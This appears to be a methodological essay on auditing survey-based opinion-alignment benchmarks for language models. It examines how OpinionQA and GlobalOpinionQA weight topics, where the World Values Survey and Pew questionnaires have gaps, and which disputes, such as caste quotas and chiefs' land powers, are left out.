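Foreign policy is a large part of this work. Since the first survey in 2002, Pew has repeatedly asked people whether they view the United States favourably, along with similar questions about China and other powers. The spring 2025 surveys repeated these questions in about two dozen countries and also asked how much confidence people had in Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Such questions suit an American organisation that wants to know how the world sees the main powers, but they are less useful for finding out what people in Kenya or Peru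 argue about among themselves.

Questions about foreign powers also mean different things in different countries. When a survey asks about the United States, Japanese respondents are judging an ally, while Americans are judging their own country, so patriotism and dissatisfaction with the government affect their answers. A benchmark that averages over many of these questions partly measures whether a model shares a country's view of foreign powers, and the result may not apply to opinions on family law or religion.

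Pew covers domestic and moral issues too. One of its questions in GlobalOpinionQA is whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. Another is whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, which resembles the choice between self-expression and security in Inglehart's theory. Durmus and colleagues report that 41 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Russians chose the economy, while the model they tested gave that answer a probability of about 1 percent. But Pew's surveys and the World Values Survey both contain questions that set democracy or freedom against material security, so combining them adds less variety than one might expect from two independent sources.

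Different surveys can also include the same statement. Durmus and colleagues give the statement that men make better business executives than women as an example of a Pew question, and it is also number 31 in the World Values Survey's seventh wave. An auditor should check whether a benchmark that draws on both archives counts such a statement twice.

### Questions that some countries never get

A country-by-question gap is a question in a cross-national archive that was not asked in a given country. Many gaps are part of the design. The master questionnaire for the seventh wave lists two extra modules and gives the reason for each:

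| Module | Countries named | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political trust | Ethiopia, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Philippines, Tajikistan, Vietnam, Zimbabwe | Pilot with TrustGov, a research programme based at the University of Southampton |
| Middle East | Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon | Cooperation with the World Bank's Middle East and North Africa programme |

The survey team planned to add more countries to both modules. The first row shows that authoritarian governments do not always keep political questions out of surveys. In Iran and Vietnam, respondents to the module judged whether the government usually acts in its own interests, a question that is not in the core questionnaire used elsewhere.

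According to the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, the European Values Study and the World Values Survey drafted their master questionnaires independently, but both include a common core of questions. The World Values Survey was responsible for countries outside Europe. Because of these administrative arrangements, a European country that took part only in the European Values Study has no answers to questions that appear only in the World Values Survey questionnaire.

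Political or moral sensitivity is a different reason for leaving a question out, and an auditor has to check it case by case. IHSN's *World Values Survey 2007, Wave 5* (2021) shows that the Chinese team asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, even though the topic seems an obvious candidate for omission. About a fifth of the sample gave no usable answer (412 invalid answers and 1,579 valid ones). Kizilova similarly found that interviewers in the pilot could ask about having a say in government under every type of regime, but in less democratic countries up to 20 percent of people declined to answer or found it hard to say. In both cases the question stayed in the survey, and the loss came from respondents who did not answer.

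The data files help to distinguish questions that a national team omitted from questions that people avoided. Interviewers in the seventh wave could enter −1 for "don't know" and −2 for no answer or a refusal. The released data also use −4 for a question that the national team did not ask. An auditor who merges all negative codes into "missing" loses this distinction. The −4 code does not record why the team omitted the question. To find the reason, the auditor needs the national questionnaire and the team's methodological report, and even these may not explain it.

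Researchers can sometimes ask about a sensitive subject indirectly. In the political trust module, half the sample sees a list of four world leaders: Angela Merkel, Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping. The other half sees the same list plus their own head of state. Respondents say only how many they trust, so nobody has to reveal an opinion of their own head of state. Because respondents are assigned to the halves at random, the difference between the two averages estimates the share who trust the head of state. If the averages are 1.4 and 2.0, the estimate is 60 percent.

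This works for researchers but not for an opinion-alignment benchmark. A single answer of "two" expresses no view of any particular leader, so a model that matches the distribution of these numbers has not matched an opinion. A builder who imports the question as an ordinary multiple-choice item adds something that counts toward the benchmark's score but covers no additional opinion.

### Whether the answers mean the same thing everywhere

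Critics argue that the questions rely on Western concepts that fit some places badly. The religion section of the core questionnaire, for example, covers belief in God, life after death, hell and heaven, and how often people attend services apart from weddings and funerals, but not karma or honouring ancestors. A Buddhist for whom religious practice is central to life may still say that God is unimportant, and that answer will count as secular on the map.

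Statisticians test a related problem called measurement equivalence. Suppose that several questions are meant to measure one underlying value, such as tolerance. The usual model for the answer of person $i$ in country $c$ to question $j$ is

$$x_{ijc} = \tau_{jc} + \lambda_{jc}\,\eta_i + \varepsilon_{ijc}$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the person's position on the underlying value, and $\lambda_{jc}$ measures how strongly the answer depends on it. The intercept $\tau_{jc}$ is the answer the model predicts when $\eta_i$ is zero, and $\varepsilon_{ijc}$ is everything else. Researchers normally want $\lambda$ and $\tau$ to be the same in every country when they compare national averages on the underlying value.

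Suppose two countries have the same average tolerance of 5, and $\lambda$ is 1 in both. For the question on homosexuality, $\tau$ is 0 in the first country and −2 in the second, because people there fear what the interviewer will think. The average answers are then 5 and 3, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the second country is two points less tolerant.

The survey's scales have often failed such tests. Seminar slides from the Laboratory for Comparative Social Research in Moscow (LCSR, 2015) summarize earlier results. Several studies of the post-materialist index had found more than one dimension, or relationships among the items that differed between countries. Alemán and Woods tested the two axes of the map and Welzel's later index of emancipative values, which combines questions on autonomy, gender equality, sexual and reproductive choice, and political voice. The slides list "poor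 fit, non-invariance" for all of them, meaning that the proposed model described the answers badly and its parameters differed across countries.

Welzel and Inglehart replied that Alemán and Woods had applied the wrong standard. They argued that answers to the questions in such an index need not correlate with one another in the same way within every country, because the index combines separate parts of a broader concept, much as an index of social status might combine income and education. They judge the index by whether its national averages correlate with other variables as the theory predicts, and they point to strong correlations with democracy.

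In a later paper, Welzel, Inglehart and colleagues added that the test can fail for purely arithmetical reasons. On a scale from 1 to 10 with an average of $m$, the variance cannot exceed $(m-1)(10-m)$. This limit falls from 20.25 at an average of 5.5 to 4.25 at an average of 1.5, where nearly everyone must be close to the bottom. Limiting how much answers vary also limits how much they can vary together, so a country where almost everybody rejects homosexuality can show different correlations even if people understand the question.

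This is a good reason not to treat a failed test as proof that people understood the questions differently, but it does not show that they understood them the same way. A correlation with democracy is also weaker evidence than it looks, because rich democracies share many features that the index could be tracking. The replies give more support for using the index to predict national outcomes than for using it to measure what individual people meant.

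The dispute directly affects any attempt to place a language model on the cultural map, because that requires combining answers into a scale. GlobalOpinionQA compares answers one question at a time, so a failed equivalence test does not invalidate its calculations. However, if Japanese respondents and the model both answer that God is unimportant, the benchmark still counts a match, even if the two answers mean different things.

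### Why questions about one country drop out

Survey designers have a strong reason to prefer global questions, which allow more comparisons between countries. A question asked in $k$ countries allows $k(k-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons. That means 2,145 comparisons for a question asked in all 66 countries and regions of the seventh wave, six for one asked in the four countries of the Middle East module, and none for one asked in a single country. Because interview time is limited, each local question leaves less time for global ones.

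Cross-national surveys, like American ones, favor long-running questions. They are therefore less likely to include a question about a recent dispute, especially if it concerns only one country.

Designers can sometimes turn a local dispute into a general question, but the disagreement may get lost. The Middle East module has a question about *wasta*, the use of personal connections to obtain things such as jobs. It mentions the views that nobody can get a job without *wasta* and that employers go by qualifications, then asks how widespread getting a job through *wasta* is, based on recent examples the respondent has come across. The nearest question in the core questionnaire asks whether hard work brings a better life or whether success is "more a matter of luck and connections". This combines luck with connections, although only connections involve a favour. Two people in Lebanon could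 also both choose luck and connections while disagreeing about whether helping a cousin into a job is a family duty or corruption.

The World Values Survey (2025) lets the researcher who leads a national survey add up to 40 country-specific questions. That researcher chooses the questions to suit their own research, has to raise the money for the fieldwork, and does not have to live in the country. The earlier brochure said that participants from each society directed its survey, to ensure an inside understanding. The extra questions can cover local disputes, but whether they do depends on one team's interests and funding. Regional surveys such as Afrobarometer have more room for questions that matter in only one part of the world.

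A benchmark that scores a model against only one country does not need questions that are comparable across countries. The *wasta* question, whose answers are in the national dataset, could therefore help show how closely a model reflects opinion in Lebanon, but not whether the model is closer to Lebanese opinion than to Japanese opinion, because nobody asked it in Japan.

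## Counting what a benchmark asks about

Pollsters' habits explain why an archive has many questions on some subjects. To find out how many a particular benchmark has on each subject, someone has to read its questions, sort them by topic and count them. An auditor needs this topic inventory before calculating topic weights. Benchmark builders have often done part of the work already. Santurkar and colleagues sorted the questions in OpinionQA by hand, and Durmus and colleagues used a language model to sort those in GlobalOpinionQA.

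### How to make the inventory

The auditor should use a list of topics made without reference to the benchmark, because a list based on the benchmark's questions can contain only topics that have questions. For example, OpinionQA's 40 narrow categories include drones and voice assistants, with seven questions each, but not drugs or the treatment of animals. A reader cannot tell from the categories whether OpinionQA has no questions on those subjects or has them under another heading. For American politics, the auditor could start from the subjects that political scientists use to sort the work of Congress, then add moral disputes that Congress seldom takes up.

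The coder then reads each question and assigns every topic that applies. One OpinionQA question asks how much the growing number of illegal immigrants working in the United States contributes to economic inequality. If coders could choose only one topic, one might reasonably choose immigration and another the economy.

At least two people should code the same questions independently. The percentage of decisions on which they agree is a poor guide for rare topics. Suppose that two coders decide whether each of 200 questions is about religion. Both say yes to 8, each says yes to 6 that the other rejects, and both say no to the remaining 180. They agree on 94 percent of the questions, but on only 8 of the 20 that at least one of them assigned to religion. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for chance:

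$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.94. The chance agreement $p_e$ is 0.07² + 0.93², or 0.87, which is the agreement expected if each coder said yes to a random 7 percent of the questions. Kappa is therefore 0.54, low enough that the coders should write a clearer definition of the topic before they count anything. When a question can have several topics, they calculate kappa separately for each one.

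The coders also need to record what kind of answer a question asks for. Many survey questions are about the respondent's life, and a topic label does not reveal this. These examples are all from OpinionQA:

| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Opinion on what should happen | Whether a single government system should provide health insurance |
| Belief about facts | Whether organic fruits and vegetables are better for one's health |
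| Forecast | Whether abortion will be legal in 2050 |
| Behaviour | How many of the guns at home are kept loaded |
| Experience | Whether the respondent has missed a promotion because of having children |
| Mood or self-description | How happy the respondent is, or whether "physically strong" describes them |
| Awareness | How much the respondent has heard about robots taking over most human jobs |

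A model has no home or children, so a match between its answers to the behaviour and experience questions and the public's is not a shared opinion. The forecast question is harder to classify, because someone who wants abortion banned and someone who wants it unrestricted may both expect it to be legal in 2050, and a model that gives the same forecast could be close to either of them. Beliefs about facts can also be politically contested, such as whether ineligible people manage to vote. It is safer to code these kinds of question separately and report results with and without them than to exclude them at the outset.

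An opinion question may get nearly the same answer from everybody. The auditor should check the human answers for this, using a threshold chosen before looking at any model's results. One possible rule counts a question as disputed if at least 20 percent of respondents are on the smaller side. The question on legal access to guns passes, since the top two answers drew 59 percent and the bottom two 40. The question on freedom of speech, which 93 percent called essential, fails. A national figure can hide a dispute inside one religious or ethnic group, so a benchmark that reports results for groups should also apply the threshold within each group.

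### OpinionQA's topics

The fifteen polls in OpinionQA have between 67 and 139 questions each, and most have one main subject. Santurkar and colleagues chose whole polls, so each choice added a large block of questions. One poll on views of gender and another on gender and leadership together have 216 questions, about 14 percent of the benchmark.

OpinionQA has only seven questions on the coronavirus pandemic, about half a percent of its total, although the subject dominated a year of polling. None of the benchmark's fifteen polls was conducted between the end of September 2019 and February 2021, and Pew began its nearly two dozen coronavirus surveys in that gap. The small share is due more to which polls were chosen for the benchmark than to which questions Pew asked.

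Santurkar and colleagues grouped the questions into 23 broad topics, some with narrower ones inside them. These are some of their counts, with each one as a share of the 1,498 questions:

| Topic | Questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gender attitudes | 155 | 10.3% |
| News and social media | 113 | 7.5% |
| Data and privacy | 85 | 5.7% |
| Guns | 73 | 4.9% |
| Robots | 43 | 2.9% |
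| Climate | 41 | 2.7% |
| Immigration | 19 | 1.3% |
| Religion | 12 | 0.8% |
| Abortion | 4 | 0.3% |

The benchmark has more questions about robots than about immigration, religion and abortion combined. That is hard to defend when readers use the benchmark to decide whether a model is closer to liberals or conservatives, though it might be reasonable in a benchmark of opinions about technology.

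These shares overlap because a question can have several topics. The counts for the 23 broad topics sum to 1,765, or 118 percent of the number of questions, so the shares cannot all be topic weights in the strict sense. Each share still shows how much the alignment score would change if the model's alignment changed on every question about that topic. For example, a gain of 0.10 on every question about gender attitudes would raise the score by about 0.010.

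To divide the score into parts that sum to the whole, the auditor can split each question equally among its topics:

$$w_T = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q:\, T \in L(q)} \frac{1}{|L(q)|}$$

$L(q)$ is the set of topics assigned to question $q$, and $|L(q)|$ is the number of topics. If the question about illegal immigrants and inequality has two topics, it counts as half a question for each. The 19 immigration questions would have a weight of 1.3 percent if none of them had another topic, and 0.6 percent if each had exactly one more. The true weight is between these figures, and calculating it requires the labels for individual questions.

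The question counts for the fifteen polls sum to 1,506, eight more than the 1,498 questions in the benchmark, and Santurkar and colleagues do not explain the difference. They may have merged questions that appeared in two polls with the same wording, or dropped a few after counting. Comparing the question texts in the released data with Pew's questionnaires should show which. The discrepancy is worth checking because, although eight questions would hardly change the weight of gender attitudes, the benchmark has only four on abortion.

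The question counts for two of the broad topics also differ from the sums of their narrower topics. Crime and security has 89 questions, but its narrower topics sum to 90, probably because one question has two labels. Political issues has 112, but its narrower topics sum to 109. Three questions may have no narrower label, or somebody may have miscounted. Santurkar and colleagues report no measure of agreement between coders, so it is also unclear how much the counts would change if other people sorted the questions.

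The counts also depend on Pew's lists, because each list entry became a separate question. One OpinionQA question asks whether men or women in top business positions are better at working out compromises, and another asks whether men or women in high political office are better at standing up for their beliefs. Ten traits and two kinds of leader would produce twenty such questions. A respondent who thinks sex makes no difference to leadership could give the same answer to all twenty, and a model that does the same would get credit for that one view twenty times. The inventory should therefore record which list each question came from and give the number of lists alongside the number of questions.

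Counting how many of the 1,498 questions ask for an opinion is harder, because somebody has to read them one at a time. Judging by their names, five broad topics are mainly personal: jobs and careers, personal finance, self-perception and values, personal health, and status in life. They have 201 labels in total, so at most 13 percent of the questions belong to them. Deleting these topics would not separate the personal questions from the rest. The question about organic food asks about a disputed fact but is under personal health, while the question about loaded guns is under guns, next to questions about gun laws.

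Having few questions on a topic also limits what one can conclude about it. The evidence that generally liberal models matched conservatives on religion comes from 12 questions, one of which asks whether a decline in membership of organised religions is good or bad for society. The finding may be right, but 12 other questions about religion could have given a different result. When Santurkar and colleagues measure consistency across the 23 topics, those 12 questions count as much as the 198 on news, social media, data and privacy.

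### GlobalOpinionQA's topics

GlobalOpinionQA's questions came without topic labels, so Durmus and colleagues took 17 topics from the websites of Pew and the World Values Survey and had a language model choose one for each question. The model put most questions under "Politics and policy" or "Regions and countries".

Neither heading identifies a disagreement. One Pew question asks whether the US government respects its people's personal freedoms. It could belong under either heading, or under "International affairs" or "Social values and attitudes", but the model had to pick one. Other headings, such as "Methodological research" and "Generations and age", make sense as sections of a pollster's website but are not things people disagree about. There is no topic for abortion or criminal justice, so questions on these would fall under a broader topic.

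The labels may also be wrong. Durmus and colleagues asked people to rate 100 of the model's translations but describe no similar check of its topic labels. Two people could do this fairly easily by labeling a few hundred questions and comparing their choices with the model's. A random sample alone may include too few questions on rare topics. If 12 of 1,498 questions are about religion, a sample of 150 will contain about one of them, so the two people should also search the full set for words such as "God", "church" and "mosque".

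Durmus and colleagues recorded the probability that the model assigned to each of the 17 topics. An auditor could use these probabilities to divide a question between topics, for example 60 percent to politics and 40 percent to religion, provided that human coders also find such questions ambiguous.

GlobalOpinionQA needs a separate inventory of questions for each country, because each country's score uses only the questions people there answered. Suppose two countries answered all 353 questions from the World Values Survey, but one answered 2,000 of Pew's questions and the other only 300. The World Values Survey then determines 15 percent of the first country's score and 54 percent of the second's. The first score depends mostly on Pew's questions about politics and foreign powers, and the second mostly on questions about family, religion and trust. The two scores may differ for this reason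 alone.

The figure of 353 is a little puzzling, since the core questionnaire for the seventh wave has 290 numbered questions. The extra questions may come from the regional modules, which people answered in only a few countries. If so, they don't affect most countries' scores, and an inventory of the whole benchmark would overstate their importance.

Lists and personal questions appear here too, and some questions are out of date. Durmus and colleagues print two entries from a list about speech, on whether the government should be able to stop people from calling for violent protests and from making sexually explicit statements. Unlike the leadership traits, these are separate disputes, because someone could easily allow one and forbid the other. Another question asks whether the economic problems of countries like Greece and Italy threaten the respondent's own economy. It divided people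 during the European debt crisis, but the archived answers reflect conditions at that time, and a model that answers for the present should not match them.

### How researchers select again

A count of topics in the full benchmark can be useless for interpreting a result based on only some of its questions. Santurkar and colleagues ran their steering test on 500 questions on which 22 demographic groups frequently disagreed, but they do not break those questions down by topic. Abortion's share would have tripled to 0.8 percent if all four abortion questions were included, or fallen to zero if none were. Selecting questions this way favours issues that divide Americans along lines such as party, religion, race and income. As on the cultural map, an issue that divides every group evenly would be excluded.

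Each choice matters more when the selection is smaller. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (Branco, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by AlKhamissi and colleagues that uses 30 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, about a tenth of the core questionnaire. Each question counts for 3.3 percent of an equally weighted average, so any topic included gets at least that much weight. Replacing two questions on trust with two on religion would shift more weight than OpinionQA gives to religion, immigration and abortion together.

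A rule can also remove a topic that nobody meant to exclude. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten commercial models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey, a survey that covered 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They included every question on values and opinions that was not specific to one country, which left 47. Their published list gives this inventory:

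| Topic | Questions |
|---|---|
| Personal values and traits | 21 |
| Gender equality | 8 |
| Climate change | 6 |
| Trust in people and institutions | 5 |
| Tolerance of gay men and lesbians | 3 |
| Income inequality, European unification, obedience, left-right position | 1 each |

None of the 47 questions is about immigration, although Europeans have argued about it for years. Survey questions on immigration usually refer to the respondent's own country, for example by asking whether newcomers are good for its economy, so the rule against country-specific questions may have excluded them. The rule is sensible for a comparison across 30 countries, but readers may not expect it to remove this subject. Of the 47 questions, 21 (45 percent) describe a fictional person who, for instance, likes surprises or wants to be rich, and ask how similar the respondent is. Psychologists designed these to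 measure basic personal values, and most of them do not concern a political or moral dispute. The choice of questions also affects the results. For most of the models, the respondents' country explained much less of the variation in alignment on these 21 questions than on the wider set.

Wightman and colleagues then put each question to every model 20 times and dropped any question that at least one model never answered. This removed eight more questions, mostly on controversial topics or specific institutions. They included the two questions that survey respondents most often left unanswered, one about where the respondent stands between left and right and the other about how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment.

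Wightman and colleagues had a good reason to keep only the questions that every model answered, because it let them compare all the models on the same questions. But the most reluctant model's refusals then limit which questions the others are scored on. The study began with 53 questions, counting alternative wordings separately. Both DeepSeek models answered all of them at least once, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered seven. Adding another model that refuses different questions would shrink the set again, and could change the first ten models' scores even though their answers stayed the same. Researchers who use this rule should publish an inventory of the questions before and after removing those that were refused, along with each model's score on everything it answered.

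### Which archives benchmarks draw on

Most studies of language models' values rely on a few surveys based on the theories of Inglehart and Welzel, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, or Geert Hofstede, who studied differences between national cultures. According to Wightman and colleagues, researchers use the World Values Survey most often. Branco and colleagues give the example of a study by Sukiennik and colleagues that describes each culture by its scores on Hofstede's six dimensions, which include individualism and the avoidance of uncertainty. Such a test leaves out questions about disputes that do not fit any of the dimensions.

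Most of the rest comes from Pew's surveys, which supply all of OpinionQA's questions and most of GlobalOpinionQA's. SubPOP, a 2025 dataset for training models to predict how groups answer surveys, also takes most of its questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, and adds some from the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey of Americans. If a model gets similar results on two benchmarks built from Pew's questions, that is weak evidence that the results would hold on other issues, because Pew chose what to ask in both.

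Wightman and colleagues point out another problem with reusing the World Values Survey. It has existed for decades, so models have probably seen its questions and published results during training. A model may then reproduce a country's answers to these questions without matching that country's opinions on anything else. This was one reason they used the European Social Survey. They suggest Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro for similar studies of other regions.

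## Finding the disagreements a benchmark leaves out

An auditor can find the disputes a benchmark omits by comparing the inventory with an outside list of contested issues. Where possible, the list should come from people other than the pollsters who wrote the benchmark's questions.

### Making a list from outside sources

The auditor starts by choosing a population and a period, since an issue that divides Ghana may not divide Botswana. Each entry on the auditor's list should state a disagreement, such as whether chiefs or the state should decide who farms village land, rather than a subject such as "land". The entries should also be about equally broad. A benchmark with one question on immigration gets full credit for the topic if the list has a single immigration entry, but covers only one entry in ten if the list divides immigration into ten disputes.

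Every source of issues has its own bias:

| Source | What it picks up | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| National and regional surveys | Issues that pollsters closer to the dispute thought worth asking about | Issues that pollsters, funders or governments avoid |
| Bills and parliamentary debates | Disputes that some politician wants to act on | Disputes that the main parties prefer to leave alone |
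| Court cases | Disputes about rights, including those of small minorities | Disputes among people who cannot afford to sue, or that no law addresses |
| Referendums | Yes-or-no disputes that reached a ballot | Disputes in places that hold no referendums, or with more than two sides |
| Open-ended answers on the most important problem | Worries in people's own words | Moral disputes that few people rank first |
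| Local news | Disputes within one town, region or language group | Slow disputes that produce no events to report |

These sources fill some of each other's gaps. A small religious minority may have no chance of getting a bill through parliament, but it can still bring a court case. A referendum shows how many voters are on each side. In 2016, for example, 52 percent of British voters chose to leave the European Union and 48 percent chose to stay, though these figures leave out everyone who did not vote.

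Published results for the "most important problem" question usually combine rare answers under "other". Those may be the answers the auditor needs, so the individual responses are worth getting. In local news, the disputes an auditor finds depend on the language of the sources. An auditor who read only English-language newspapers in India would mostly find disputes that interest those papers' readers.

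Comparing two sources gives a rough idea of how many issues both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one list has $n_1$ issues, the other has $n_2$, and $m$ issues are on both, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose parliamentary debates give 60 issues, local news gives 50, and 20 are on both lists. The lists contain 90 different issues, but the estimated total is 150, so about 60 are missing. The formula assumes that an issue on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. In practice, prominent disputes reach both parliament and the newspapers, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

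The auditor should finish the list before reading the benchmark's questions, because otherwise they may be tempted to drop issues that are hard to match. Each entry also needs evidence that ordinary people disagree about it, because politicians, journalists and scholars sometimes argue about things that hardly divide anyone else.

### Four kinds of absence

An issue on the list can be missing from a benchmark for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason:

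| Kind of absence | What the auditor finds | What would fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Never polled | No question in any archive | A new survey |
| Polled but not used | A question in a national or regional survey that the benchmark leaves out | Adding that question and its existing answers |
| Polled in some countries only | A question with country-by-question gaps | New fieldwork, or a comparison limited to the countries with answers |
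| Polled only in foreign terms | A question on the subject whose options do not match the positions people take | A new question, and a survey that uses it |

Auditors will struggle to prove that nobody has polled an issue, because the question may be in a small national survey in a language they do not read. They can more safely record which questionnaires they searched and which search terms they used. Those terms should be the ones people use locally. Indians call caste quotas "reservation", for example, so a search for "affirmative action" could miss a question about them.

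An auditor can easily miss that a question describes a dispute in terms foreign to it, because a keyword search still counts the question as a match. A simple test is to write down the main positions in the dispute and check which answer someone with each position would choose. If people on opposite sides would choose the same answer, the question does not cover the dispute.

### Six disputes checked against the questionnaires

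The seventh-wave master questionnaire of the World Values Survey, including its two extra modules, has no question on any of the six disputes in the table below. The middle column lists the questionnaire's closest questions.

| Dispute | Closest questions in the World Values Survey | Closer questions elsewhere, or where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| Caste quotas in India | None on caste | Pew's India survey, on caste discrimination and marriage |
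| Whether Indian law should restrict religious conversion | Whether one's own religion is the only acceptable one (170) | Pew's India survey, on childhood and present religion |
| Chiefs' power over land in parts of Africa | Private or government ownership of business (107) | Afrobarometer, on chiefs' influence |
| Religious family law in Muslim-majority countries | Divorce (185), rule by religious law (239), religious authorities interpreting laws (242) | Arab Barometer |
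| Indigenous territorial claims in Latin America | Environment or economic growth (111) | Latinobarómetro |
| Which languages should be official | Neighbours who speak another language (26), language spoken at home (272) | National surveys |

These absences are from only one questionnaire. GlobalOpinionQA may still cover some of the six disputes, because most of its questions come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys. Durmus and colleagues released the full set of questions, so an auditor can search it for words such as "caste", "chief" and "sharia" and read the matches. National teams may also have added questions that are not in the master questionnaire. The table omits OpinionQA because all its respondents live in the United States.

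India reserves a share of government jobs and university places for disadvantaged castes and tribes, and Indians have long argued about who should qualify. Pew Research Center's *Religion in India* (2021) draws on face-to-face interviews with 29,999 adults and has separate chapters on caste, religious segregation and nationalism. The study is separate from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys, so its caste questions are a clear example of questions that a benchmark builder could have used.

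Pew Research Center's *Survey of Religion and Social Life Questionnaire for Field Work* (2021) asks many questions in terms that Indians would recognise. It asks how important it is to stop women in the respondent's community from marrying into another caste, and asks the same about men. It also asks whether a person who eats beef can be Hindu. The World Values Survey's master questionnaire has no similar questions.

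However, people's views on quotas can't be inferred from their views on caste. Pew Research Center asks whether India has a lot of discrimination against Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes, the official categories used for quotas. Someone who sees widespread discrimination may still consider quotas the wrong remedy, while someone who sees little may think quotas are the reason. A model could match the public's answers on discrimination without matching the public's views on quotas.

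The same is true of religious conversion, which several Indian states restrict by law. Critics say these laws violate religious freedom. Pew asked people which religion they grew up in and which they have now, which shows how many have changed religion but not how many want the law to stop others from doing so. The nearest question in the World Values Survey, about whether only one religion is acceptable, doesn't show this either, because someone who agrees might want free conversion to win converts or a ban to avoid losing members.

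In many African countries, unelected traditional leaders help decide who may use land. Afrobarometer, a research network, asks about these leaders directly. It has run eight rounds of surveys in about 39 countries since 1999 (Afrobarometer, 2022).

Logan and Katenda (2021), in *African citizens' message to traditional leaders*, report that an average of 54 percent of people across 22 countries said traditional leaders have some or a lot of influence over allocating land, ranging from 81 percent in Ghana to 25 percent in Botswana. But this question is about who has power now. A Ghanaian who wants the state to take over and one who wants the chief to stay in charge could both answer "a lot".

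Differences between groups are hard to interpret for the same reason. In Zimbabwe, Afrobarometer (2021) found that 75 percent of rural residents but 41 percent of city residents considered chiefs influential in allocating land. The two groups may not disagree about anything, because chiefs may have more control over land in villages than in cities.

Other Afrobarometer questions divide people more. Across the 22 countries, 60 percent said that chiefs mostly look out for their communities, 21 percent said that chiefs serve their own interests, and 14 percent said that they serve politicians. Opinion in Ghana was more evenly divided, with 44 percent choosing the community and 40 percent the chiefs' own interests. The question counts as disputed under the earlier rule, which requires at least 20 percent on the smaller side.

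Surveys can also show that an issue is less contested than it seems. Scholars have debated for decades what role chiefs should have in modern African societies, and some argue that chiefs undermine democracy. Only 12 percent of the public agreed, and 56 percent wanted chiefs to have a bigger role in governing their communities, while 11 percent wanted a smaller one. An auditor who listed questions from academic writing alone would probably overestimate how much these ones divide people, at least on average across the 22 countries.

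Some questions were asked in only part of the region. Before the pandemic, Afrobarometer asked people in 16 countries whether chiefs mostly compete or cooperate with elected leaders. It then dropped the question to make room for questions about the pandemic, so a benchmark that used it would have no answers from the countries surveyed later in the same round.

**Religious family law.** In many Muslim-majority countries, religious law affects marriage, divorce and inheritance, and people disagree about how far it should. The World Values Survey has three related questions, but none of them fits this dispute:

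- One asks how good it would be to have a system governed by religious law with no political parties or elections. Someone who wants an elected parliament and religious courts for divorce has no suitable answer.
- Another asks how essential it is to democracy that religious authorities ultimately interpret the laws. A person may want them to do so but think that this has nothing to do with democracy.
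- The question on divorce asks only whether it is justifiable. It leaves out who may grant a divorce and whether wives and husbands should have the same right to one.

The survey's Middle East module mentions marriage only once, in a list of things people may have borrowed money to pay for. Its 38 numbered questions cover subjects such as government performance, job satisfaction, bank loans, roads and air quality.

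**Indigenous territory.** Suppose an oil company wants to drill in a forest that an indigenous community claims. One resident wants the community to have a veto and would use it to protect the forest. Another also wants the community to have a veto but would accept the drilling for the jobs. A third thinks the national government should decide. The World Values Survey asks whether the environment or economic growth should have priority. That question separates the first two residents, who agree about who should decide, and it cannot show where the third stands on the territorial claim.

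**Official languages.** People may disagree about which languages schools, courts and civil service exams should use. The World Values Survey records the language people speak at home, with up to five options per country, and whether they would object to neighbours who speak another language. A person could welcome such neighbours and still want a single official language. The choice of official language could matter a great deal in India, where Pew's questionnaire lists 17 interview languages, but recording which language someone speaks does not show which one they want the state to use.

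### Are the archives wide enough?

One could argue that survey archives already cover most disputes and that benchmark builders just draw on too few archives. The cases above partly support this. Durmus and colleagues write that by relying on two surveys they inherit the "assumptions, and caveats" of the social science behind them, but they chose to use only those two.

The unused data would also suit a benchmark well. Pew Research Center breaks down its Indian results by six religions and six regions. The sample includes 3,336 Muslims and 1,782 Sikhs, enough to compare a model with each group, although the 109 Jains are too few for precise results. Afrobarometer interviews between 1,200 and 2,400 people per country. Its land question is also in the 2021 data for South Africa, which was not among the 22 countries above, with entries for 1,600 people (Afrobarometer, 2023). In 2024, interviewers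 in Namibia still asked about corruption among traditional leaders (Afrobarometer, 2025). A benchmark builder could add several questions on caste and chiefs without paying for new interviews.

The defence is weaker when the auditor looks for the exact dispute. Adding these questions would give the benchmark more material on India and Africa, but the benchmark still wouldn't show whether a model is closer to supporters or opponents of reservation.

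Some questions in an archive may also have no published answers. Pew's India questionnaire marks at least 14 items as "held for future release". One is labeled ABORT, so it is presumably about abortion. Other entries, such as "NO Q8", mean only that no question has that number. An auditor should record held items separately, because their data may be released later, and a benchmark builder could then include an issue that was missing.

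Detailed surveys are expensive, too. The India survey took more than three years, according to the John Templeton Foundation, which contributed $2.5 million, or about $83 per interview. At $2.5 million each, similar surveys in the 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey's seventh wave would cost $165 million. Costs vary a lot between countries, but this gives some idea of why few surveys cover one country's disputes in such detail.

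Adding countries to an existing survey increases the number of people who answer the master questionnaire, but it does not cover disputes that the questionnaire leaves out. According to IHSN, the goals for the seventh wave included both expanding from 60 countries to 80 and adding new topics.

The best way to test the defence for family law and indigenous territory is to search Arab Barometer and Latinobarómetro. The auditor should check every round, because a regional survey may include a topic once and then drop it. Each question also has to pass the test of positions. A question about trust in religious leaders would not cover family law, and a question about whether the respondent is indigenous would not cover land claims.

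### Disputes missing within the United States

The last of OpinionQA's fifteen polls ended on July 18, 2021, so the benchmark cannot cover disputes that began later. It has no question on whether the United States should keep arming Ukraine against Russia's 2022 full-scale invasion. It has many questions on robots but none on how schools should respond to ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022.

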